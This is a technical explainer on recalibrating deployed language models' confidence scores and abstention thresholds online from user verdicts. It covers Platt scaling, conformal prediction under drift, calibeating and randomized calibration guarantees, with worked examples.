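# Online recalibration of deployed language models from streaming user feedback

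## What is adjusted after launch, and why does a setting made before launch go wrong?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can attach to each answer a number for how likely the answer is to be right. The system's operator can then show users only the answers whose number is above a cut-off. Both the number and the cut-off usually come from tests on a fixed set of questions before launch. They can become wrong after launch because users ask other questions, facts change, and the model's supplier swaps in a new version. Online recalibration keeps adjusting both while people use the model, based on evidence of how earlier answers turned out.

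Suppose a customer asks a software company's help assistant which subscription plan includes single sign-on, and the model answers "the Team plan" with a raw confidence of 0.91. A calibrator, a small function that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence, lowers this to 0.78. The system shows the answer because 0.78 is above the operator's threshold of 0.75. At 0.70, it would have abstained, perhaps by passing the question to a human agent. The customer tries the Team plan, finds no single sign-on and clicks thumbs-down. That click is a verdict, which is any signal that an answer was right or wrong, such as a correction, a failed software test or an expert's label. The system then lowers the corrected confidence it will give to the next raw 0.91, raises the threshold slightly, or does both. The step size sets how much one verdict changes these values. A round is one query and the system's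 response to it, and rounds are numbered t = 1, 2, ..., T.

The system commits to its confidence before the verdict arrives, so the score at round t can draw only on verdicts from earlier rounds, and later corrections to that score don't count. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay fixed. An update changes only one threshold or perhaps two numbers in the calibrator, so it takes little compute or time and is easy to undo. However, it can't correct a wrong answer such as "the Team plan".

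### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, give the usual informal definition of calibration: among answers with a confidence near p, the share that is correct is also near p. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Whether a model meets this definition depends on the stream of questions, so it can be well calibrated on tax questions and badly calibrated on chemistry. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, describe this by calling calibration local to a distribution.

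Ten answers are enough to calculate the standard measures by hand. In this example, the model gave five of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other five 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors | Sum of log losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 4.92 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 3.77 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Here the ECE is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.20, or 0.25.

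The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a correct one scores 0.01. The average over the table is 3.05/10 = 0.305. Log loss averages −ln p for correct answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, with a wrong answer scoring 2.30 at 0.9 confidence and 4.61 at 0.99. The average log loss over the table is 0.869.

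Brier score and log loss are proper scores, which means that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the system reports confidence q, the expected Brier score is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.6. ECE lacks this property. A system that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, because half of them are correct, but its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall and is unreliable on small samples. For these reasons, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score and log loss as their primary measures and ECE as a secondary one.

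### Platt scaling: a correction with two numbers

The model in the table is overconfident in both groups. Platt scaling, a method from 1999 that remains a strong baseline, repairs this with the map

$$m^{a,b}(p) = \text{sigmoid}(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b),$$

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line and the sigmoid function reverses the stretch. With a = 1 and b = 0 nothing changes. A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, which suits an overconfident model, and a value above 1 pushes them outward. The number b shifts all scores up or down together. Temperature scaling is the same map with b fixed at 0.

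In ordinary, batch Platt scaling the operator collects answers with known verdicts, picks the a and b that minimise log loss on them, and leaves the pair alone from then on. For the ten answers in the table the best pair is about a = 0.45, b = −0.59. It sends 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.4, exactly the accuracies of the two groups. ECE falls to zero on those ten answers, the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.24 and log loss from 0.869 to 0.673. (The system that always reports 0.5 would score 0.25 and 0.693, so the proper scores do pick up the difference that ECE misses.)

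Much of the method's appeal is that it fits only two numbers and so needs little data. But this also limits what it can correct. As long as a is positive, the map keeps answers in the order of their raw scores, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one when both score 0.9. Gupta and Ramdas also note that for some data no choice of a and b achieves calibration, even without drift. They developed an online version that revises a and b as verdicts come in.

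### One threshold from ten scores

When a question has several candidate answers, an operator may want a prediction set instead of a single confidence number. A prediction set is a list of candidates that is shorter when the model is more confident. Coverage is the share of rounds in which the set contains a correct answer. Split conformal prediction is the standard method for building these sets, and it needs only a model and a batch of calibration questions with known answers.

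Suppose the operator has ten such questions and a target error rate, alpha, of 0.2. For each question, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Sorted, the scores might be

0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70, 0.92.

With m scores, the conformal threshold is the score at position (m + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.70. For a new question, the set includes every candidate whose score is at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.52, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

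This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order in which the ten old questions and the new one might have arrived is equally probable. If so, the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. The chance that it is among the nine lowest is 9/11, or 82%, which meets the 80% target. This holds regardless of the model's quality, though a poor model gets larger sets. The batch also needs a minimum size. With alpha at 0.1 and only eight calibration questions, the formula selects the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every candidate.

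### Showing an answer or abstaining

The same cut-off can govern abstention, so that the system shows the top candidate if its score is at most 0.70 and otherwise shows nothing. A scoring scheme in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains why the rule should be a cut-off. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds τ. This holds only if p is the real probability. An overconfident model that reports 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time will answer when it should abstain, and will score −0.25 per question on average.

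An operator usually wants to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers the system gives. If a system shows 60 answers in 100 rounds and 12 are wrong, its selective risk is 12/60 = 20%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions answered, here 60%, participation. A system can always lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions if its confidence ranks answers well, so neither figure means much without the other.

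The conformal guarantee does not carry over to selective risk, because it counts all rounds and selective risk counts only those in which an answer is shown. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, does not solve the problem either, as Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. It requires a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold moves, and selective risk can go either way. For example, if two of ten shown answers are wrong, a slightly stricter threshold raises the risk from 20% to 22% if it removes a correct answer and lowers it to 11% if it removes a wrong one. Lin and Dong therefore offer a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set grows large. At a target of 15%, they measured error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical exam questions, while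 answering 46.2% and 58.7% of them, respectively.

An operator who ignores the distinction can miss the target. *SHIFT-JEV*, a 2026 paper on abstention in language-model decision systems, used an ordinary split conformal threshold to try to keep errors among the answers given to 10%. In tests under shifted conditions, it reports an error rate of 12.1% among those answers, with the limit exceeded in 9 of 27 tests.

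### How exchangeability fails

The a and b of Platt scaling, the ninth of ten scores and the help assistant's 0.75 were all set from past data, so they are right for new rounds only if those rounds resemble the calibration questions. Gupta and Ramdas distinguish three kinds of drift, which occur in any combination in real deployments. In covariate drift, the inputs change but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not, as when customers start to ask about billing instead of passwords. In label drift, the overall share of each outcome changes. In regression-function drift, the chance of a right answer to the same input changes.

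A setting made before launch goes wrong most plainly when the topics change. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) set a conformal threshold on one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and tested it on another. They did this for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a target of 90% coverage. For each of their 16 open models, coverage fell well below the target on some pairs, and for several models it did so on more than half.

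A setting made before launch can go wrong when the mix of questions changes, even if the subjects stay the same. Salem and colleagues set an abstention threshold on school science questions, split equally between easy, medium and hard, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers given. They then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. For the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. The average error rate was 9.9%, so the change removed the threshold's safety margin but did not push average errors over the limit. The effect is inflated because the definition of "hard" relied on the model's own scores. When difficulty was taken from a different model, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

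A poorly set threshold can also make a model decline questions too often. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from a harder benchmark to the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% under a threshold fitted to those questions. Two other models answered none. Unnecessary refusals draw no complaints about wrong answers, and an operator who watches only the error rate will not notice them.

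Calibrators fitted on one task can also make scores less reliable on another. Afrin and Shihab studied language models acting as judges, which score the answers of other models, and moved calibrators between eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarisation. Platt scaling fitted on one task gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 34% of 448 transfers. Temperature scaling, which fits one number instead of two, did worse than no correction in 13%. Refitting the temperature on just 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced that to 9%. Each test set held only 24 items, so the results of single transfers are noisy, but a few fresh labels also helped when they repeated the experiment with answers from a second model.

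Changing either the calibrator or the acceptance threshold without checking the other can make decisions worse, even as the probabilities improve. In one experiment with a fixed rule to accept any answer scoring above 0.5, a Platt calibrator fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

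Facts that change after training are harder to handle, because the model's confidence often does not reflect the change. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six open models 3,511 questions about who holds a post or owns a company, using dated records to establish which answers had changed since each model's training data ended. They scored each method by how often it ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. One such method, which flagged the most uncertain fifth of answers, missed 55% of the cases in which the model named someone from an earlier term. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.80 to 0.93, so that activity contains information about the changes that the confidence score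 lacks. A calibrator that receives only the confidence score therefore cannot identify the stale answers. Once enough answers at 0.9 prove stale, it can lower the confidence of all answers at that score, including the correct ones.

A dashboard that tracks accuracy and average confidence may not reveal a change in how confidence relates to correctness. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of all answers have confidence 0.25 and half have 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated, so overall accuracy is 50%. If the relation reverses, so that answers at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers at 0.75 are right 25% of the time, accuracy and the distribution of scores stay the same, but every score is off by 0.5.

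Rewriting the prompt, the standing instructions sent with each question, has a milder effect. Salem and colleagues kept the abstention threshold set for their default prompt but switched to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among the answers given rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, even though the system answered fewer questions. With a formal rewording of the prompt, the error rate was 7.8%. Setting a new threshold for the reasoning prompt brought the error rate back down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

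### Changes to the model and its settings

Many operators rent a model through a supplier's interface and cannot see when it changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that updates to proprietary models may alter both answer quality and calibration.

Such changes are common enough to plan for. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer a given model. They compared the returned probabilities over time and found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. The test can detect a single step of extra training, and it does not distinguish a new model from new hardware. Some of the changes may therefore have left calibration unaffected, and the operators who relied on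 these endpoints had no practical way to tell.

The same model can produce different confidence scores under different settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, October 2026) isolates this effect by varying two settings that operators often change after launch. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Temperature controls how sharply the model concentrates probability on the most likely candidates.

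The four-candidate example above shows how temperature alone can break a threshold. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The probabilities 0.52, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.69, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.01. The cut-off is still 0.30, so the second candidate drops out of the set. If that candidate was correct, the system now makes an error it would not have made before the temperature change, on the same question and with the same weights.

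Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models, of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four datasets with fixed answer options. They combined three levels of quantization with four temperatures to get twelve configurations. The deployed system used the most compressed weights and a temperature of 0.5, and the target was 90% coverage. They computed the threshold once under those settings (the matched case) and once under each of the other eleven. Average coverage across the eight models was as follows.

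| Dataset | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, which covers phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but the worst mismatch still left six of the eight models below it. The loss of coverage follows no simple pattern. With quantization fixed and results averaged over deployment temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 0.890 for one model down to 0.220 for another. A mismatch can also err on the safe side by making the sets larger than necessary.

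The audit tested small models choosing from fixed options, not models giving open-ended answers. The following argument, however, does not depend on model size. If calibration scores and new scores come from different distributions, they cannot be exchangeable, so the proof of coverage no longer applies. In the extreme case, where every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, coverage is zero.

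An operator who knows all the possible configurations in advance can compute a threshold for each and use the largest, which restored coverage almost everywhere in the audit. But hedging can produce sets that rule out almost nothing. A more elaborate scheme, designed to infer the configuration from the model's output, averaged 4.96 candidates per set for one model on questions with five options.

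### What the verdicts reveal

The new questions alone, without verdicts, are enough to repair part of this. Lin and colleagues gave more weight to the calibration questions that most resembled the new subject, which raised the median coverage of all 16 models but made the sets somewhat larger. This approach assumes that similar questions lead to similar errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that any method without verdicts needs some assumption of this kind. For example, a model's answers could be right a quarter of the time on one new topic and three quarters of the time on another, with questions and scores that look identical. Without verdicts to tell the topics apart, any method must report the same confidence for both, so it is off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

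How much they tell depends on which verdicts arrive. Suppose a question has candidates A, B, C and D, and B is correct.

| Feedback | What the system learns |
|---|---|
| Full labels | B is correct, whatever the system showed and even if it abstained |
| Bandit | After showing A: A is wrong, and nothing about B, C or D |
| Semi-bandit | After showing the set {A, B}: B is correct. After showing {A, C}: the set missed |
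| Intermittent | Any of the above, but only in some rounds |
| Delayed | Any of the above, but only after further rounds have gone by |

Most of the theory assumes full labels after every round. A help assistant gets only bandit feedback, which covers just the answer it showed, and that feedback is intermittent and late. Bandit feedback is less of a handicap for a calibrator than it looks, since log loss requires only knowing whether the shown answer was right. But when the system abstains, it gets no such feedback, because users can't judge an answer they didn't see.

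Judging an update rule under drift requires a measure that does not assume stable conditions. The usual one is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed setting, chosen in hindsight with all T verdicts in view. If a calibrator has a total log loss of 610 over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed pair of a and b would have had 590, its regret is 20, or 0.02 per round. Regret's main strength is that a bound on it can hold for any sequence of questions and outcomes. But regret only compares the learner with the best fixed setting. As Gupta and Ramdas point out, the best fixed pair may itself be badly calibrated, in which case a learner that only matches it will be too. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), a rule that makes prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success, instead has a guarantee about the long-run share of misses.

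Missing verdicts call for inverse probability weighting, which divides each observed verdict's contribution by the chance of observing it. If an answer had a 1 in 5 chance of receiving a verdict and got a thumbs-down, it counts as 1/0.2 = 5 errors. Four times in five the same error would have gone unobserved and counted as zero, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it varies more when the chances are small, because a single verdict with a 1% chance of appearing counts 100 times. The method also requires knowing those chances. An operator who picks answers to check at random knows them exactly, but when customers choose which answers to rate, the chances are unknown and may depend on whether the answer was wrong, which would cause selection bias.

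## How can a confidence calibrator learn from one verdict at a time?

The simplest way to keep a calibrator current is to refit it at intervals. An operator who uses Platt scaling might refit a and b to the latest 1,000 verdicts after every 100 rounds. Gupta and Ramdas use a similar rule, windowed Platt scaling, as a baseline, but each of their refits uses every verdict so far.

Another simple calibrator divides the confidence scale into bins instead of fitting a curve. It counts how many recent answers in each bin were right and reports that share as the corrected confidence. If 62 of the last 100 answers with a raw score above 0.9 were right, the next answer in that range gets a confidence of 0.62. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a sliding-window version for systems that abstain. If a higher bin is less accurate than a lower one, the system merges those bins and abstains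 whenever an answer falls in them. It then moves the threshold for answering to the lowest confidence at which recent accuracy exceeds the target.

### Fast tracking and noise

A running average does the same job without storing a window of verdicts. After each verdict in a bin, the estimate moves a fraction η, the step size, of the way toward the outcome:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1 - \eta) \cdot \text{old estimate} + \eta \cdot y,$$

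where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With η = 0.04, an estimate of 0.80 falls to 0.768 after a wrong answer and rises to 0.808 after a right one. Old verdicts fade gradually, so the estimate has a memory of roughly 1/η verdicts, as Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, notes of a method that uses such averages to compare several models.

The step size determines how quickly the estimate responds to a change in accuracy and how much it fluctuates when accuracy is constant. The figures below are for a bin whose true accuracy is 80%.

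| Step size | Typical error while accuracy is steady | Verdicts needed to cover half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 69 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 3 |

At a step size of 0.20, the estimate recovers from a change almost at once, but it is often 0.67 or 0.93 when the true value is 0.80. The verdicts counted in the last column must all fall in the same bin. With answers spread evenly over ten bins, collecting 17 verdicts in one bin takes about 170 rounds, even if every answer gets a verdict.

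Rare verdicts make the problem worse. If an operator checks 5% of 1,000 answers and divides them among 20 bins, each bin gets two or three verdicts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) considers this case and notes that a fading average can adjust to a change only after it has happened. For drift that repeats on a known cycle, the paper proposes a model with a periodic term, which can anticipate the change. But with so few verdicts per bin, a standard approximation for fitting that model fails, and every period without an error pushes the estimated accuracy closer to 100%.

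### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses every verdict to fit the same two numbers, a and b, so it avoids splitting the data. If z is the logit of the raw confidence, the corrected confidence is p = sigmoid(az + b). Choosing a and b to minimize log loss is ordinary logistic regression with z as its only input. Efficient algorithms for online logistic regression already existed, and Gupta and Ramdas apply them to Platt scaling.

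For a single verdict y, the slope of the log loss is (p − y)z with respect to a, and p − y with respect to b. A confident mistake therefore gives a large push, and a confident success a small one in the opposite direction. The simplest algorithm, gradient descent, would subtract a multiple of this slope from a and b. Gupta and Ramdas chose the online Newton step, which also keeps a 2 × 2 matrix A that adds up past slopes and scales down later moves:

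$$g_t = (p_t - y_t)\,(z_t,\ 1), \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + g_t g_t^{\mathsf T}, \qquad (a,b)_{t+1} = (a,b)_t - 10\,A_t^{-1} g_t.$$

The calibrator starts at a = 1 and b = 0, so it initially leaves confidence scores unchanged, and A starts at 100 times the identity matrix. A final step keeps (a, b) within a distance of 100 from zero, though this limit rarely matters. These settings stayed the same in all the experiments.

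Suppose the first answer has a raw confidence of 0.9, so z = 2.197, and it is wrong. The slope is 0.9 × (2.197, 1) = (1.98, 0.90). Multiplying the slope by the inverse of A and by 10 gives a step of (0.189, 0.086), so a falls from 1 to 0.811 and b falls from 0 to −0.086.

| Round | Raw | Corrected | Verdict | New a | New b | A raw 0.9 now becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | Wrong | 0.811 | −0.086 | 0.845 |
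| 2 | 0.6 | 0.560 | Right | 0.828 | −0.043 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.855 | Wrong | 0.655 | −0.121 | 0.789 |

The second verdict concerned an answer at 0.6, but it also changed the correction at 0.9. This sharing lets the method learn from few verdicts, but it also means the method can't repair one part of the scale without affecting the rest.

The moves shrink as A grows. If the calibrator had first seen 1,000 answers with a raw confidence of 0.9, and 90% of them were right, the same mistake would lower a by about 0.03 instead of 0.19. Smaller moves suit a stable stream but slow the response to drift that starts late. Gupta and Ramdas suggest algorithms that control regret on the most recent data as a possible improvement.

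Their guarantee compares the calibrator with the best fixed pair whose distance from zero is at most B. If raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, B is at least 1 and there are at least ten rounds, then for any sequence of questions and verdicts

$$\text{regret} \le 2\,(e^B + 10B)\,\log T + 1.$$

With B = 1, which covers the uncorrected scores and the best pair for the ten answers in the previous section, regret is at most 235 after 10,000 rounds (0.024 per round) and 352 after a million (0.00035 per round). The bound for gradient descent grows with the square root of T instead of its logarithm. The Newton bound is weak when raw scores need a drastic correction, because it contains the term $e^B$. An algorithm called AIOLI has a bound without that term, but it ran more slowly and calibrated less well in initial tests.

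The regret bound does not guarantee calibration, because under drift the best fixed pair can be nearly useless. In the earlier example, the relation between scores of 0.25 and 0.75 and correctness reverses. If the reversal comes halfway through the stream, answers with either score are right half the time overall, so the best fixed pair is a = 0 and b = 0, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. A calibrator could satisfy the bound by doing the same.

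The method can do better than its benchmark. In one simulation, Gupta and Ramdas trained a model on the first 1,000 of 6,000 points and let the inputs drift away from the training range. While the model stayed accurate, the calibrator barely changed its predictions. When the predictions stopped matching the outcomes, the calibrator moved the predictions to between 0.2 and 0.4. Near the end, the model predicted the opposite of the truth, and the calibrator's parameter *a* turned negative, which reversed the predictions and restored high accuracy.

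### Tracking: using the past accuracy of each bin

Online Platt scaling fits a curve with only two parameters, which can't match every pattern of errors, so Gupta and Ramdas add a second correction that they call tracking. They sort the Platt-scaled scores into ten bins and replace each new score with the share of earlier answers in its bin that were right. If a new score falls between 0.7 and 0.8, and 85% of the earlier answers in that bin were right, the system reports 0.85.

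The method comes from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), which starts from the fact that a Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between a score and the accuracy of the answers that receive it. The refinement part measures how mixed right and wrong answers are among those with the same score. For the ten answers in the previous section, the Brier score of 0.305 splits into 0.065 for calibration and 0.24 for refinement. The Platt correction fitted to them removed the calibration part and left the refinement part unchanged.

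That repair requires knowing all the verdicts in advance. Foster and Hart proved that tracking, which uses only earlier verdicts, achieves nearly the same reduction on any sequence. They call this calibeating, because the new forecasts beat the old ones by at least the old calibration error, apart from a small shortfall. After T rounds, the shortfall is on the order of the number of bins times log T, divided by T. For ten bins and 10,000 rounds, it is about 0.009, ignoring constant factors. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem amounts to keeping regret low separately in each bin, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Finer bins may sort the answers better, but the calibrator has to learn the accuracy of each bin separately.

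Tracked scores can be miscalibrated. Suppose answers in one bin are right 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 50% of the time after that. After 333 more rounds, the running average is still 0.8, so the system reports 80% confidence in answers that are right half the time. Placing tracking after online Platt scaling helps because the Platt step adapts to some of the drift before answers are sorted into bins. If a new bin's first answer is right, its average is 1, and a mistake on the next answer would make the log loss infinite. Scores therefore have to stay away from 0 and 1 when log loss is used.

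### Tests on drifting data

Gupta and Ramdas tested these methods on four public datasets, to predict which bank customers respond to marketing, who defaults on credit, which customers leave a company, and whether a fetus is healthy. The base model in every test was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model. The methods received the true outcome after every prediction.

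They created drift by sorting the data. For the bank dataset, they ordered 12,000 customers roughly by age and trained the forest on the first 1,000, so later customers were progressively older than those in the training data. They sorted the other datasets by sex, location and a measure of acceleration, and repeated each test 100 times.

Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the raw model, Platt scaling fitted once, and windowed Platt scaling. Adding tracking gave the lowest error on every dataset. Shuffling the data to remove the drift shrank the differences, but the version with tracking still had the lowest error. Changing the bin width from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 made little difference.

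These results give only modest support for updating after every verdict. On the real datasets, refitting every 100 or 500 rounds did almost as well as online Platt scaling, and it fell far behind only on artificial data with stronger drift. Windowed histogram binning, a refitted version of the bin averages described above, often beat online Platt scaling on shuffled data but gave mixed results under drift. Combining a curve with bins gave the most consistent results.

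### Can calibration hold on any sequence?

Each of these calibrators turns past verdicts and a raw score into one definite number. No such rule can stay calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who sees the number before deciding the outcome can make the answer right whenever the number is 0.5 or lower and wrong whenever it is higher. Every score is then off by at least 0.5, however many verdicts the rule has learned from. Users do not behave like this, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also covers every pattern of drift.

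Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against such an opponent by choosing its scores partly at random. The opponent may know the odds of each score but not which one the forecaster has drawn. A rule that Foster published in 1999 randomizes only between neighboring scores. It divides the scale into bins of width epsilon and always reports the midpoint of a bin. If, for some midpoint, the share of right answers among those given that score so far falls inside its bin, the rule reports that midpoint. Otherwise, at least one pair of neighboring midpoints always has a lower score that has been too low and a higher score that has been too high, and the rule chooses randomly between them.

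Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide. Answers scored 0.65 have been right 75% of the time, 0.05 above the top of their bin. Answers scored 0.75 have been right 60% of the time, 0.10 below the bottom of theirs. The rule reports 0.65 with probability 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and 0.75 with probability one third. If the next answer is right, it increases the error at 0.65 or reduces the error at 0.75, depending on which score was reported. A wrong answer has the opposite effects. Weighted by the size of the existing errors, the expected increase and the expected reduction cancel whichever outcome the opponent picks, since 2/3 × 0.05 = 1/3 × 0.10.

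In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2022) call this "backcasting" because the rule corrects its past record rather than predicting anything. They stress that the random draw must stay secret until the outcome is settled, but a chatbot that displays its confidence reveals the draw before the user gives a verdict. The displayed score can't change whether the answer is right, but it may influence that verdict. For such cases, Foster and Hart offer a weaker standard called continuous calibration. It pools nearby scores gradually, so 0.699 and 0.700 count as almost the same forecast. Rules without randomness can meet this standard even when everyone sees the score first.

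### Keeping the scores informative

A calibrated score can still be useless, like the constant 0.5 for the ten answers in the previous section. Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's rule on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, and after about 2,000 forecasts it gave a 35% chance of rain every time, close to the actual frequency of about 37%. A help assistant that is right 70% of the time could likewise attach 0.7 to every answer. A threshold of 0.75 would then block all its answers, and one of 0.65 would block none.

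Such a forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the average of the squared accuracies of the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The ten answers above fall into two equally sized bins with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4, so their sharpness is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. Putting all ten in one bin gives 0.25, and separating right from wrong perfectly would give 0.50. The model's raw scores therefore carried very little information, and recalibrating them could not have added more.

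Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, show how to keep whatever information the raw scores carry. They sort answers into bins by raw score and run a separate randomized rule in each bin. Their task, which they call online recalibration, requires new scores that are calibrated on any sequence and have almost as low a loss as the raw scores. The method works because the raw score is nearly constant within a bin, and a calibrated rule does at least as well as any constant score.

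Kuleshov and Ermon prove that recalibration is impossible in general for any loss that is not proper. Absolute error is one such loss. If every third answer in a stream is right, a calibrated forecaster must settle on 1/3, which gives an average absolute error of 0.44. A forecaster that always says 0 has an error of only 0.33, so absolute error is lower for the miscalibrated forecaster. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023) extended the recalibration method to numerical outcomes in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*. On energy efficiency data, it lowered calibration error from 0.332 to 0.116, compared with 0.170 for a version without randomization.

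Gupta and Ramdas use the same construction with online Platt scaling as the informed forecaster and Foster's rule inside each bin. For any sequence, the expected calibration error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{2}{\epsilon\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term is the error from reporting only midpoints, and the second is the error from estimating each bin's accuracy from a limited number of verdicts. With epsilon = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 after a million. Choosing the best bin width for each T lowers these bounds only to 0.20 and 0.063. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires bins 0.05 wide and 2.56 million verdicts. At 10,000 verdicts, the guarantee allows about as much error as the uncorrected model had in the ten-answer example.

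The guarantee on sharpness is similarly loose. At epsilon = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it allows a loss of about 0.20, while an uninformative forecaster and a perfect one differ by at most 0.25. The measured losses in the drift tests were below 0.005, except on the fetal-health data. Tracking also had a lower calibration error in those tests than the randomized method, even though the randomized method has a calibration guarantee and tracking does not.

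More recent methods narrow this gap between theory and practice. Kuleshov and Ermon's method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$ rounds to bring calibration error down to epsilon while adding at most epsilon squared to the Brier score. A 2024 method by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) reduce this to $1/\epsilon^3$ and prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For epsilon = 0.1, these formulas give 100 million, 10,000 and 1,000 rounds, though the constants they omit may be large.

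Hu and colleagues also tried their method on a classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs, over 200,000 rounds. From the midpoint on, they flipped each correct label with probability 0.2. The raw scores had a calibration error of 0.154. Tracking reduced it to 0.058, and the new method reduced it to 0.012. Used alone, the new method classified 78.6% of the images correctly at a cut-off of 0.5. Running it after tracking raised that to 82.4%, with a calibration error of 0.013.

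### How fast calibration error can fall

The classical rate for calibration on any sequence follows from a trade-off between rounding and noise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains it through a forecaster who knows each true chance but rounds it to one of m values. Over T rounds, rounding adds a total error of at most T/m. If the forecaster uses every value equally often, each value covers T/m rounds and its outcomes miss their expected total by about √(T/m), so the misses add up to about √(mT) across all m values. The two errors balance when m is the cube root of T, giving a total of about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the average error per round is $T^{-1/3}$, or 0.01 after a million rounds. A theorem from game theory shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the true chances can do as well by randomizing.

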